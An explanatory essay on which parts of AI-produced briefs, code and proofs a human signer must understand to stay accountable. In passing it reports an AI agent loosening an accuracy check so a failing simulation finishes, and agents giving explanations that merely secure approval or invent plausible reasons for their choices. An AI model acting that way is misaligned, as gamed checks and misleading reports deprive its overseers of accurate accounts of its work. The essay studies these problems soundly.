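# Which Parts of AI-Generated Work a Human Must Understand to Remain Accountable for It

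## What it means to answer for work that someone else did

Accountability for AI-generated work concerns the human signer who vouches, by signature, approval or authorship, for a deliverable that an AI system largely produced. A deliverable is a finished piece of work that other people will rely on. Lawyers file briefs that a language model drafted, engineers approve code that no person typed, and scientists publish papers whose analysis and prose a machine produced. People have always vouched for work that others did, but they now disagree about how much of it a signer has to understand for the vouching to be meaningful when a machine did the work and there is far more of it than anyone can read closely.

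In an invented but ordinary case, a lawyer receives a forty-page brief from an AI system at four in the afternoon. The brief defends her client, a supplier who delivered late, by arguing that the buyer had waived the deadline, and it cites sixty court decisions. She signs and files it at five. If she spent the whole hour checking the decisions, she had one minute for each and no time for the argument that connects them. What may a judge who sees her signature the next morning infer from it?

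Answering for work that someone else did means, at the least, being the person who can be called on to explain it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the lawyer is the actor and the court is the forum. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, the actor is only handing out information. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. He does not think transparency is enough. If the lawyer published every instruction she gave the AI system, the court could read them, but nobody would be obliged to answer for the work.

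Liability is narrower and means bearing the legal or financial consequences of a failure, whether or not one can explain it. If the lawyer's firm has promised to cover any loss the client suffers from a bad brief, the firm is liable even if nobody else there has opened the document. The lawyer may also have to answer for the brief without being liable, as when the judge questions her sharply and trusts her next filing less, but she owes nobody any money.

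Verifying a part of the work means confirming by a check that it is correct, which a person can do without understanding it. A clerk with a legal database can confirm that all sixty decisions exist and that the quotations match without knowing whether they help the client. Understanding a part of the work means being able, without help, to explain it, say what would change it, and recognise when it is wrong. The lawyer could understand the whole argument in this sense and still not know that its main precedent does not exist, because she never looked it up. Understanding the brief also does not make someone accountable for it, since opposing counsel may well understand it better than anyone.

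Under Bovens's definition, a person can be accountable for work she does not understand, because the definition does not require her to be good at explaining it. The judge can summon the lawyer who signed at five, question her and penalise her, so she is accountable even if she can say little beyond the fact that an AI system wrote the brief. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) holds that accountability requires understanding suited to the responsibility in question, but also that a lack of understanding does not necessarily remove responsibility where an organisation had an obligation to acquire the knowledge. These two claims are consistent if understanding is something a signer owes, rather than a precondition for being answerable. On that reading, the lawyer must also answer for her ignorance. Whether she does owe that understanding, and for which of the forty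 pages, remains open.

### What understanding consists of

Philosophers usually start by contrasting understanding with knowledge. A person can know an isolated fact because someone told them, whereas understanding involves grasping how things depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who understand engines. They can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. The philosopher Alison Hills calls this kind of ability "cognitive control". Someone may accept on another person's word that one thing holds because of another, yet have only a dim sense of how the two are related. A person who understands the relation can use it to draw new inferences.

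The difference is easy to test in the lawyer's case. She may know from a one-page summary that her client should win because the buyer waived the deadline. To explain the argument, she would have to say what the buyer did that amounted to a waiver. To say what would change it, she would have to work out whether it would still hold if the buyer had complained about the delay in March. To recognise an error, she would have to notice, for example, that a decision on page twelve, which the brief treats as settling the point, concerned a different sort of contract.

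Some philosophers doubt that understanding requires a special mental ability. Kareem Khalifa accepts that it involves abilities but thinks they are the ones scientists already use to test explanations and discard bad ones. This disagreement matters little for signers, because on either view understanding something enables a person to do things that merely being told it does not.

A more practical dispute is whether people can gain understanding by being told, since an AI system will readily explain its own draft. The classicist Myles Burnyeat denied that understanding passes from speaker to hearer in the way that knowledge does. Others point to easy cases, such as when someone arrives late and says "traffic", and everybody understands why. According to the encyclopedia's summary of their answer, telling works when the hearer already has the right conceptual background. If so, the same AI-written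 explanation of a supply contract will help a lawyer who handles such contracts every week much more than one who normally handles divorces.

Signers are also poor judges of whether they have understood. In *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, Grimm (2006) describes a hallmark of understanding: people can typically articulate what their understanding rests on. But the feeling of being able to do so is unreliable. The psychologist Frank Keil has argued that people frequently have illusions of understanding. They think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, but are badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues conclude that, in work with AI, finding an explanation clear, expressing confidence or even producing a correct answer does not demonstrate understanding. The definition above includes the words "without help" because the lawyer could relay good answers to the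 judge's questions if she had the AI system open on her desk.

How much understanding is enough depends on who needs it and what for. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities, though neither could do the other's job. The required depth can also vary within a single piece of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes independent examinations of whether the people responsible for AI research understand it. These would require thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves and the process that led to it, but only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They would require no more understanding of the root causes of a model's behaviour than the field as a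 whole has. That last allowance is sensible, because the recipient would learn nothing about a particular signer from a standard that no expert can meet.

The necessary understanding can be shared among several people. For team research, Bodkin and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect one named person to answer for every aspect, and ask instead that some responsible human be able to answer for each important one. Zhu and colleagues set further conditions on what they call collective understanding. The members' knowledge has to be complementary, and they must be able to find it, combine it, examine disagreements and renew it when people leave. Storing the answer in a shared folder is not enough. These conditions matter because much of understanding lies in how the parts connect. If one associate at a law firm understands a brief's waiver argument, another understands its damages calculation,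 and nobody can say how losing the waiver argument would affect the damages, then nobody understands the brief as a whole.

### How delegating to an AI system differs from delegating to a colleague

A law partner who signs a document drafted by a junior associate has rarely read every case it cites, and few people object to this. She relies partly on the associate, who has passed a professional examination, wants to keep his job, and will have to answer her in person if she asks whether he actually read a decision he cited.

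An AI system has no such stake. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes this difference in scientific computing. A scientist who loosens an accuracy check so that a failing simulation can finish knows that she may personally face the consequences. An AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) may take the same shortcut, but the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Engineers can retrain, restrict or switch off the agent, but these controls act on it afterwards, whereas the prospect of a sanction influences a person beforehand.

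One could object that nobody holds an autopilot accountable, and that holding manufacturers and operators responsible works perfectly well. DeBardeleben agrees with much of this, but replies that the organisation's liability must lead to controls before the action takes place, or it will mainly matter afterwards. He also concedes that the difference may be negligible for a system that only reads and summarises. A drafted brief lies somewhere in between, since it has no effect until someone signs it. But a lawyer who delegates the brief to a machine is the only one with something to lose if it is wrong, whereas the partner shared that risk with the associate.

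She can question the AI system about its draft, but its answers need checking too. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they have the facts wrong, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. They also warn that AI systems may be reluctant to challenge a request. Research on aviation and medicine has found the same reluctance in human juniors, but a good associate who thinks the partner has asked for the wrong argument may still say so. When the producer does not, a mistake in the specification (the statement of what the work is meant to achieve) can end up in a document that looks competent.

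This doesn't mean the work is worse. In mid-2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put Claude's code roughly on a par with its engineers' own and expected it to become strictly better within the year, The Decoder reported. But a bad draft no longer looks bad. A junior lawyer who hasn't grasped the law tends to write muddled paragraphs, which alert the partner, whereas an AI system can be fluent and wrong in the same sentence. In *HAIF*, a proposed framework for managing teams of people and AI systems, Bara (2026) argues that polished output gets less scrutiny when it needs more, and that finding its errors takes the same expert skills the organisation hoped to need less of. Bara has yet to test the framework in the field, but the worry is at least consistent with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

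The amount of AI-generated work also makes it hard to check. An AI system can generate a twenty-page report in seconds, as Bara notes, but validating it takes hours. The scale is clearest in software, where engineers propose code changes through pull requests, which others review before anyone merges them. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that on GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million in one month, though people may have rewritten many of them afterwards. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

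Approval on that scale is limited by what management researchers call the span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They do not offer a number, and it presumably varies a lot with the task. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint on how fast code gets through at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

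Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand. This affects what one can fairly ask of signers, because people could understand much of the work they now approve without understanding. The lawyer, for example, spent an hour on a brief she could have mastered in two days.

### Three kinds of work and four positions

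A lawyer signs a legal filing and submits it to a court, where a judge and an opponent will act on it. An engineer signs off on a code change by approving its pull request, which lets the change into software that other people run. A scientific paper carries its authors' names, and other researchers build on its results.

How much a check can settle varies between and within these kinds of work. Tomašev and colleagues observe that people can delegate with very little trust when the result is easy to verify, as with a mathematical proof or formally verified code. Open-ended research calls for either a highly trusted producer or expensive, laborious oversight.

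There are four main positions on what the signer must understand. The most demanding is that the signer must understand everything in the deliverable or not sign it. A more moderate position requires understanding only the critical parts, where an undetected error would change what the recipients believe or do. A third holds that a sufficiently reliable check can replace understanding, so the signer needs to know what the check covers and how far to trust it. The fourth doesn't require understanding, only that someone bears the legal and financial consequences when the work fails.

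## The view that the signer must understand everything

Mathematicians defend this view most firmly, and they think it describes how their field already works. In September 2026 nine senior researchers formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they made their group independent and accept no payment. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, sets out one of the most important norms of mathematical scholarship, which is that authors "should understand the mathematical argument" of their paper, should have checked for themselves that it is correct, and should "take full responsibility for the content".

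Verifying an argument is different from understanding it, so an author can do one without the other. AGMAI also connects the norm to the custom of mathematicians giving seminars on their major advances and taking questions from colleagues.

AI systems can now give people arguments that those people can neither follow nor check. AGMAI's recommended response depends on whether anybody understands the result. If a responsible mathematician fully understands a paper, the old rules apply, and that person should post a public draft, submit the paper to a journal for peer review and give talks explaining it.

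If nobody understands the result yet, the laboratory whose model produced it should do most of the work. It should search the literature and credit earlier sources, even for ideas the model found independently. It should have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper and deposit the paper in an archive that no AI company controls. It should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should explain how it chose the problem and, when it releases many results together, how many comparable problems its models failed to solve. Where possible, it should also supply a version that a computer can check. AGMAI then wants the laboratory to help pay for people to work out what the proof means, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money.

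So even these defenders want laboratories to release significant results as soon as possible, even if nobody understands them yet. They hold the laboratory responsible for making sure that human understanding follows, whereas an author is supposed to have it already. AGMAI would prefer that the situation did not arise, and asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. When OpenAI released over 700 manuscripts a week later, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), in its *Statements*, accused the company of ignoring that request.

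On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. AGMAI drew on a survey, with over 600 replies, of how mathematicians thought a company in that position should release its results. AGMAI reports that "a clear plurality" supported the recommendations, but a plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were self-selected. The mathematician Martin Hairer, a member of the group, concedes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that its nine members aren't a representative sample either. The survey is decent evidence of what mathematicians want from OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they think every author must understand everything, since no question covered that.

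An earlier statement has broader support but requires less understanding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated 2 June, has more than 4,400 signatories and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It grew out of a workshop of about 60 people the previous autumn, and Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, reports that the drafters argued at length over the wording. They value proofs for showing why a conclusion is true as well as for making it certain. When authors use automated tools, responsibility for correctness and for citations "remains exclusively with the human authors". The drafters never say that authors must understand every step, and at most suggest that professional bodies might require "human descriptions of central arguments" that machines produced. An author could provide these while understanding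 little of the remaining detail.

### A proof that nobody understands

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Many considered the hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, the most important open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which computers can check proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), released the next day by specialists in the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the proof is correct and proves the right statement. Mathematicians still disagree about what a proof is worth when no human understands it.

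Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary mathematical language. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he first said a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. He also guessed that most of those pages would turn out to be unnecessary. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

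AHM (2026) drew the strongest conclusion about accountability in its *Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. It said that no human "can reasonably claim to be responsible for, or even to understand," the proof, and that this way of producing mathematics seems designed to excuse people from responsibility. AHM also doubted that any mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct, but the specialists' checks largely resolved that doubt a day later.

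Alpöge is accountable, in Bovens's sense, for publishing the proof and for claiming that it is one. He put his name to the release, people could call on him to explain it, and his reputation was at stake when he explained the page count. But at least for now he cannot explain the argument, and apparently neither can anyone else. AHM treats this as if nobody were responsible at all. A more exact complaint is that the one person who can be questioned cannot answer what mathematicians most want to ask, which is how the argument works.

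In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede try to explain why that should trouble people who accept the result. They say proof is an unusual reason for believing something because a reader can in principle go through it without trusting anyone, whereas someone who hears about a laboratory experiment has to trust the people who ran it. A reader can do this only if the proof is intelligible, meaning that human mathematicians can grasp it, and shareable, meaning that experts can pass on its ideas and discuss them. Few people could get any ideas out of 17 million lines of code, so those who accept the Riemann proof are relying on checking programs and on the people who ran them.

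A lot depends on the words "in principle". De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians routinely trust colleagues outside their own expertise, and that published proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. A patient reader could follow any single step of the Lean proof, though probably without seeing why the steps lead where they do. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Duede and Kevin Davey discuss an older example, the computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody could survey the whole computation, which required checking 1,834 basic configurations, but people understood the procedure because the program followed rules that a mathematician could have used by hand. Deep learning systems lack that transparency. With the Riemann proof, people understand how the checkers work but not how Claude found the argument.

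The argument implies that recipients need the signature less when the work is easier to understand, because they can examine the reasoning themselves. A judge who can follow the lawyer's waiver argument can reject a bad inference in it without asking the lawyer. Recipients have to rely much more on the signer when they cannot follow the work, but the signer is also least likely to understand it in those cases.

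Some mathematicians expect this problem to be temporary. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports, at second hand, Scott Armstrong's view that understanding will now come after a proof instead of before it. He expected mathematicians to need some weeks to understand a 166-page machine-produced proof. Nobody knows how long 60,000 pages will take. A judge who has to rule on a motion by a set date can't wait for an explanation the way mathematicians can.

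### Why understanding should matter to a signature

Defenders of the view tend to give three reasons together: understanding helps authors find errors, it lets them answer questions, and human knowledge is valuable in itself. Only the first two reasons concern accountability.

Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, makes the case about errors from experience. He uses language models heavily in his own mathematical research and is happy for one to supply the key idea of a proof, but he will not put his name to an argument just because it sounds convincing. He worries about small mistakes surrounded by a lot of sensible mathematics, such as an extra assumption or a theorem applied where it does not hold. Like Bara, he thinks polished writing makes such mistakes harder to notice. Idrissi asks other models to look for faults before he reads an argument critically himself, but he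 does not count their agreement as confirmation, because different models' errors are not independent.

This is a good reason to understand work that nothing else can check reliably, but a weaker one when something else can. No team of readers would have found a hidden gap in 17 million lines by understanding them, whereas several independent programs could check every line. Idrissi accepts that practice should change if evidence shows that particular systems make fewer mistakes than people on particular tasks. He would still audit those systems, because they may perform differently after an update or on a new subject, and nobody would notice without audits.

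An author's duty to answer questions about a paper does not depend on how many errors it contains. In March 2026, members of TYPES, a mailing list for researchers in the theory of programming languages, discussed students who send conferences AI-generated papers they don't understand. Sterling (2026), in *AI-generated conference submissions*, called this a severe breach of ethics, "even if the AI-generated stuff turned out to be totally sensible". Another contributor thought the issue was practical, not moral, because the system breaks down once verifying a paper takes longer than producing it. That is a problem for reviewers, but solving it would not answer Sterling's objection. Even if a program could instantly confirm that a student's paper was correct, the student would still be presenting as their own an argument they could not discuss.

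The best argument for understanding everything, rather than only the important parts, is that the signer does not choose the questions. A judge may ask a lawyer about the waiver argument in her brief or why footnote eleven cites a decision from another state, and the lawyer can't know which in advance. If, by signing, she assures the court that she can explain the brief, she overstates what she can do whenever there is a part she doesn't understand.

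That argument is a little too strong, though. Seminar speakers sometimes tell a questioner that they will have to look something up, and nobody concludes that they should not have written the paper. The audience expects the speaker to be able to find the answer and recognise it, so complete understanding in that sense does not require perfect recall.

Even if human understanding is valuable to mathematics, it does not follow that any particular signer must have it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They fear that a flood of true-or-false answers could damage the field that gives those answers their meaning. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians endorsed their declaration within two weeks. If a student works out a readable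 version of the Riemann proof in 2030, mathematics will have gained the understanding the medallists care about, but this will not change what Alpöge could explain when he released the proof in 2026.

Most of the dissent among mathematicians is about this third reason. Juhász (2026), in *AI and Mathematics*, argues that the purpose of research is to enlarge public knowledge, not to give researchers a rewarding journey. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI in a few weeks but prefer to keep running experiments to gain a deep understanding themselves. He thinks that if mathematical problems matter to the public, those who would keep AI away from them should explain what the public gains. This is a persuasive argument against a ban, but it does little to show that authors may sign what they do not understand. Juhász's own example of a useful result is a checkable, human-readable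 proof that others can study and generalise, and the Riemann proof is so far only checkable.

Others doubt the motives behind the defence of understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for how many papers they publish. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman thinks the June declaration protects the culture of mathematics more than its values. Both criticisms may be fair, but neither addresses the problem of a student who cannot answer a question about their own paper.

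### Teams in which nobody understands the whole

A more serious objection is that competent, honest people have long signed work they only partly understood. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes this point in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, spans thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians also build on theorems they have never fully understood. Nguyen writes that expertise "is not exhaustive; it is selective". This is even more obvious in experimental physics. ATLAS, a particle-physics collaboration that McBurnett mentions, has thousands of authors, and it would be absurd to expect each of them to understand every detector component and every line of analysis.

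In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) explains why such reliance can be reasonable. In his simplest case, one person has evidence for a claim, and a second has only good reasons to think that the first has evidence. The second person may not have done the inquiry, may be unable to do it, and may not understand the evidence even when shown it. Hardwig argues that the second person's belief in the claim is still rational. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members would become, because each of them could examine a smaller share of what was known. He calls the ideal of always thinking for oneself romantic and "thoroughly unrealistic". Someone who pursued it in every field would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

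If Hardwig is right, relying on work one does not understand is not irresponsible in general. But his argument does less to justify signing it, because he explains when a person may believe something, and signing involves more than believing. A patient may reasonably trust a cardiologist's diagnosis without being entitled to sign the medical report. Hardwig also insists that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. A physicist in a large collaboration can trust the detector group because somebody in that group understands the detector. If a lawyer trusts an AI system's reading of a court decision that no person has opened, her chain of trust does not reach anyone who can produce the evidence and defend it.

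The TYPES discussion centred on the same point. Martin Lester asked whether it was unethical to submit a paper containing a co-author's proof that he had not checked or did not understand, if he trusted the co-author's honesty and judgement. He thought it was fine, but asked what would change if the co-author were an AI system. Two graduate students may submit a joint paper without fully checking each other's work, and Lester wanted to know why one student should not do the same with a machine that seems about as capable as a classmate. He did not recommend this, and noted that current rules forbid it.

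Shulman (2026), in *AI-generated conference submissions*, replied that the duty to understand belongs to the authors as a group. They can jointly claim to understand the paper if every part has an author who understands it. An AI system does not count as an author because it cannot take responsibility.

This reply defends the view against the example of large collaborations, but it also weakens the view, because Shulman accepts that an individual author may sign for parts they do not understand, provided they have a colleague to rely on. AGMAI's two categories do not clearly cover this case. If different authors understand different parts of a paper, there may be no single mathematician who "fully understands" it, but it is also not a paper that nobody understands. Shulman's rule also requires less than the collective understanding that Zhu and colleagues describe, because nobody has to know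 how the parts fit together.

Shulman also excludes the AI system for a reason that has little to do with how well it understands. A machine that could explain its proof better than any human co-author would still not count, because it cannot take responsibility. On this account, the understanding must belong to someone who can be held to their answers. That fits accountability well, but it makes the rule much harsher for people who work alone. Two associates who divide a brief may each leave half of it to the other. The lawyer who signed at five had only an AI system to share the work with, so under Shulman's rule she had to understand all forty pages herself or find another person willing to answer for the rest.

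## The view that the signer must understand only the critical parts

Under a more moderate view, a lawyer who works alone could sign the brief if she understood its critical parts, which are those where an undetected error would mislead the judge or her opponent. She would still have to master the waiver argument, but she could rely on a clerk to check the procedural history, and she wouldn't have to be able to explain all sixty decisions.

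This view builds on Zhu and colleagues' point that people need the understanding their own responsibilities require. In another of their examples, an imaginary energy-storage material degrades with use, and two explanations fit the temperature records equally well. Scientists studying the material need to understand why the records cannot show which explanation is correct and what observation could. The operators need neither explanation, but they have to apply the approved operating limits and recognise a reading that calls for a specialist. Zhu and colleagues add that accountability also requires access to the evidence and the authority to decide. If the lawyer understood the waiver argument perfectly but her firm would not let her delay the filing to fix it, holding her alone responsible for the result would be unfair.

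Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, applies a similar idea to executives who approve recommendations that AI systems helped to produce. He thinks they could not feasibly reconstruct every operation of a model and might learn little from trying. They need an adequate account of the premises that matter, the unresolved limitations, and who has the power to intervene. If nobody can give them that account, Hill suggests that they commit to less, or to something easier to reverse, instead of asking for more documentation. For the lawyer, this could mean cutting an argument she cannot assess from her brief. Hill offers this as theory and has not tested it.

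### Reasons that a signer can check

An AI system will readily explain its premises, and a signer can approve the explanation without learning anything from it. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Jérémie Lumbroso of the University of Pennsylvania proposes describing this problem by distinguishing two things that language does when people delegate work. "Cybernetic" language coordinates action, and it succeeds when the world comes to match the words, as when someone asks for the salt and gets it. "Epistemic" language coordinates understanding, and it succeeds when the words match the world and the listener can check that they do.

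Lumbroso worries about language that looks like an explanation but only serves to secure approval. Suppose an AI agent reports that two versions of some code conflicted and that it kept the newer one. The reviewer can't tell from that sentence whether it is a true account or a gloss that heads off further questions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a component somebody had removed, the reviewer can check that claim. The added reason also implies that the agent might have chosen differently if the component were still there.

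Lumbroso turns this into a criterion that every consequential choice should come with a condition, testable by a third party, under which it would have gone differently. In his example, a team is choosing how users will stay logged in to a phone app. The record recommends one method and states that the team should switch to another if security reviewers require a cancelled login to stop working at the very next request. A reader can check whether the reviewers require that. Lumbroso contrasts this with a record stating only that a wrong choice would take a week's work to correct, which gives no reason to change course. When he audited ten such entries from his own projects, he found this mistake in all ten.

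In the lawyer's case, a useful note might explain that the brief leads with waiver because the buyer accepted two earlier late deliveries without objecting, and that it should lead with another argument if the buyer did object to either. She could check this against the client's emails in ten minutes. The note could still be wrong, and Lumbroso accepts that an agent may fill in a plausible condition that had nothing to do with its choice. But a specific claim like this is much easier to refute than a general assurance that waiver is the strongest argument. He also proposes testing such records by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the choice changes as predicted, but he hasn't yet run the test.

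The best illustration of the middle position is a mobile app that Lumbroso left entirely to AI systems to build. He knew what the app had to let people do and why, but he did not know the programming language, the architecture or the conventions of the platform. The AI systems gave a reason for each implementation choice and sent screenshots of what they had built. He tried each task the app was supposed to support. When the text on one screen was too small, he explained that users would have about one second to read it, which gave the AI systems a principle they could apply to later screens.

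He never had to read the code. Lumbroso describes his position with three grades of reason. A reason is legible if an outsider can read it, contestable if it comes with an account of what would overturn it, and verifiable if someone can check it against what the system does. He could verify the reasons about the app's purpose. He could read and contest the reasons about its implementation, but someone else would have had to verify them.

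Whether that is enough depends on the app. If the worst possible failure is a hard-to-read screen, Lumbroso understood the critical parts. If the app stored medical records, how it protected them would also be critical, and he would have needed someone who could verify that part, because being able to contest a reason is of limited use to a person who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

Lumbroso reports two other tasks he delegated. In one, an AI system designed the initial architecture of a software project within a few hours and returned six open questions, with enough context that he could answer them from his phone. In the other, he described a problem with his lecture slides in one sentence and had a working navigation strip three minutes later, thanks partly to design notes he had written earlier. He calls these illustrations, not evidence. They are one practitioner's reports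 about his own work, with no comparison group, and he concedes that a skilled person using a capable model might have got good results anyway.

The fourth case comes from the public record of a tool Lumbroso maintains for freeing disk space. A draft recommended that one option be off by default, until a collaborator checked the code and found that it had been off since 2022. The record includes both the recommendation and its withdrawal. Lumbroso doesn't claim that his way of keeping records led the collaborator to find the error, but the collaborator could find it because the draft rested on a premise that somebody could look up.

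Lumbroso's negative example comes from criminal sentencing in Virginia. Judges saw a ticked box recommending an alternative to prison for low-risk offenders, and they could follow or ignore it without giving a reason. An econometric study found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than those they gave white defendants. Lumbroso objects that nobody reading the file could tell whether a judge had weighed the recommendation or acted out of habit. He does not argue that requiring written reasons would have narrowed the racial gap.

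### What makes a part critical

Which parts are critical depends first on how much harm an error could cause. If the brief gets a court clerk's name wrong, somebody will correct it, but the client could lose the case if the brief wrongly states that the buyer never objected to late delivery.

It also matters whether anything besides the signer's understanding would catch the error. The clerk's database would expose an invented decision, but not a real one about the wrong kind of contract. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) gives some idea of where automated checks currently fall short. It compares human and AI comments on the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. AI reviewers made more of the comments about faults that a machine can check, while humans made nearly all the comments about whether an instruction was trivial, outdated or went too far. In 109 of 139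 cases where both reviewed the same file, a human caught a substantive problem that the AI reviewer missed. These were AI reviewers in ordinary use, and a purpose-built one might do better.

Even a better reviewer would miss errors that depend on facts only the human knows. For example, the client may have mentioned on the phone that the buyer had complained in March, and nobody wrote it down. An AI system could then build a flawless argument on a false premise, and a second system with the same documents would approve it. The human may also be the only one who knows the client's goals. If the client hopes to keep selling to this buyer, a brief that accuses the buyer of bad faith may be legally sound but work against that goal.

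In *The Decision No One Authored*, Walton (2026) describes how a signer can end up serving a purpose that nobody chose. He imagines a recruiter working from an AI system that ranks job applicants by predicting who will be a "high performer", as the firm's old hiring records define it. The recruiter can overrule any ranking, but nobody at the firm decided to look for this kind of performer when filling this job. Walton argues that somebody has to exercise judgement about what the system is for, what counts as good output, how to verify it, whether to act on it, and whether to stand behind the final version. The machine can do everything else. The recruiter need not make all these judgements herself, since a manager could have settled the purpose and the standards beforehand.

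This is a strong argument for treating the specification as critical in almost any deliverable, because a mistake in it affects every page. But Walton demands more than understanding. Even if the recruiter could explain and defend the firm's definition of a high performer, Walton would still object that nobody had chosen it.

Finally, some parts are critical because people will ask about them, and signers can predict most of the questions. A judge is much more likely to ask about the waiver than about footnote eleven. A lawyer loses little if she has to look up the footnote, but if she has to look up why her client should win, the judge will reasonably question what her signature meant. This holds even if reliable checks have shown that the argument is correct, because the judge wants an explanation as well as a right answer.

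The expected loss from one part of a deliverable is roughly p(1 − c)L, where p is the chance that the part contains an error, c is the chance that the checks catch it, and L is the loss if they don't. The figures below are invented for illustration, and L is in arbitrary units.

| Part of the brief | Chance of error (p) | Chance that checks catch it (c) | Loss (L) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
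| Boilerplate | 5% | 90% | 1 | 0.005 |
| Key assumption | 2% | 10% | 100 | 1.8 |
| Key assumption, once the lawyer understands it | 2% | 70% | 100 | 0.6 |

The boilerplate is more than twice as likely to contain an error, but the expected loss from the key assumption is 360 times as large. The last row treats the lawyer's understanding as one more check that catches most errors in the assumption. Studying the assumption reduces the expected loss by 1.2, while understanding the boilerplate perfectly would reduce it by at most 0.005. If she has only an hour, she should spend it on the assumption.

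The formula doesn't account for whether anyone will ask her about a part, so it can't determine everything she needs to understand. It also shows that the rest of the brief carries some risk, since a hundred boilerplate passages would together have an expected loss of 0.5, nearly as much as the assumption has once she has studied it.

Financial auditors have long reasoned this way. *AS 1101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards for American public companies, divides the risk of a bad audit into three components. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to a serious misstatement, leaving aside the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls miss the misstatement, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. The greater the first two, the more evidence the auditor has to gather.

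Auditors depart from the simple formula in one respect. Under PCAOB's *AS 2110*, they decide which risks are significant from inherent risk alone, without crediting controls. A good control can change how they test an item, but it cannot remove the item from the list of significant risks. The same caution makes sense for AI-generated work, because people can easily overestimate how many errors their checks catch. In the example above, the checks would have to catch 99.75% of errors in the key assumption to make it as safe as the boilerplate.

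### Finding the critical parts

A signer may not know which parts are critical until she has understood the rest. Suppose a footnote on page thirty defines "delivery" as the date of shipment. It looks like boilerplate, but it determines whether the lawyer's client was late. If the lawyer skipped the footnotes because she assumed they were unimportant, she would not find out that this one mattered.

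Auditors have a partial method for finding the critical parts. The PCAOB tells them to begin with an overall understanding of the company and work down to the accounts that matter, asking "what could go wrong?" in each. They look for complexity, subjective assumptions, unusual transactions and changes since the previous year. They must also presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue. If later evidence contradicts their original assessment, they have to revise it. The lawyer could likewise read all forty pages once, to learn how the parts depend on each other, and then study a few pages closely. Her profession could also name some critical parts in advance, much as Bodkin and colleagues propose setting different depths of understanding for different parts of AI research.

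This reply is convincing, but it means that the middle position saves less time than it was supposed to. The lawyer has to read everything and know the field well enough to recognise an odd definition. An hour would probably still be too short, though an afternoon might be enough.

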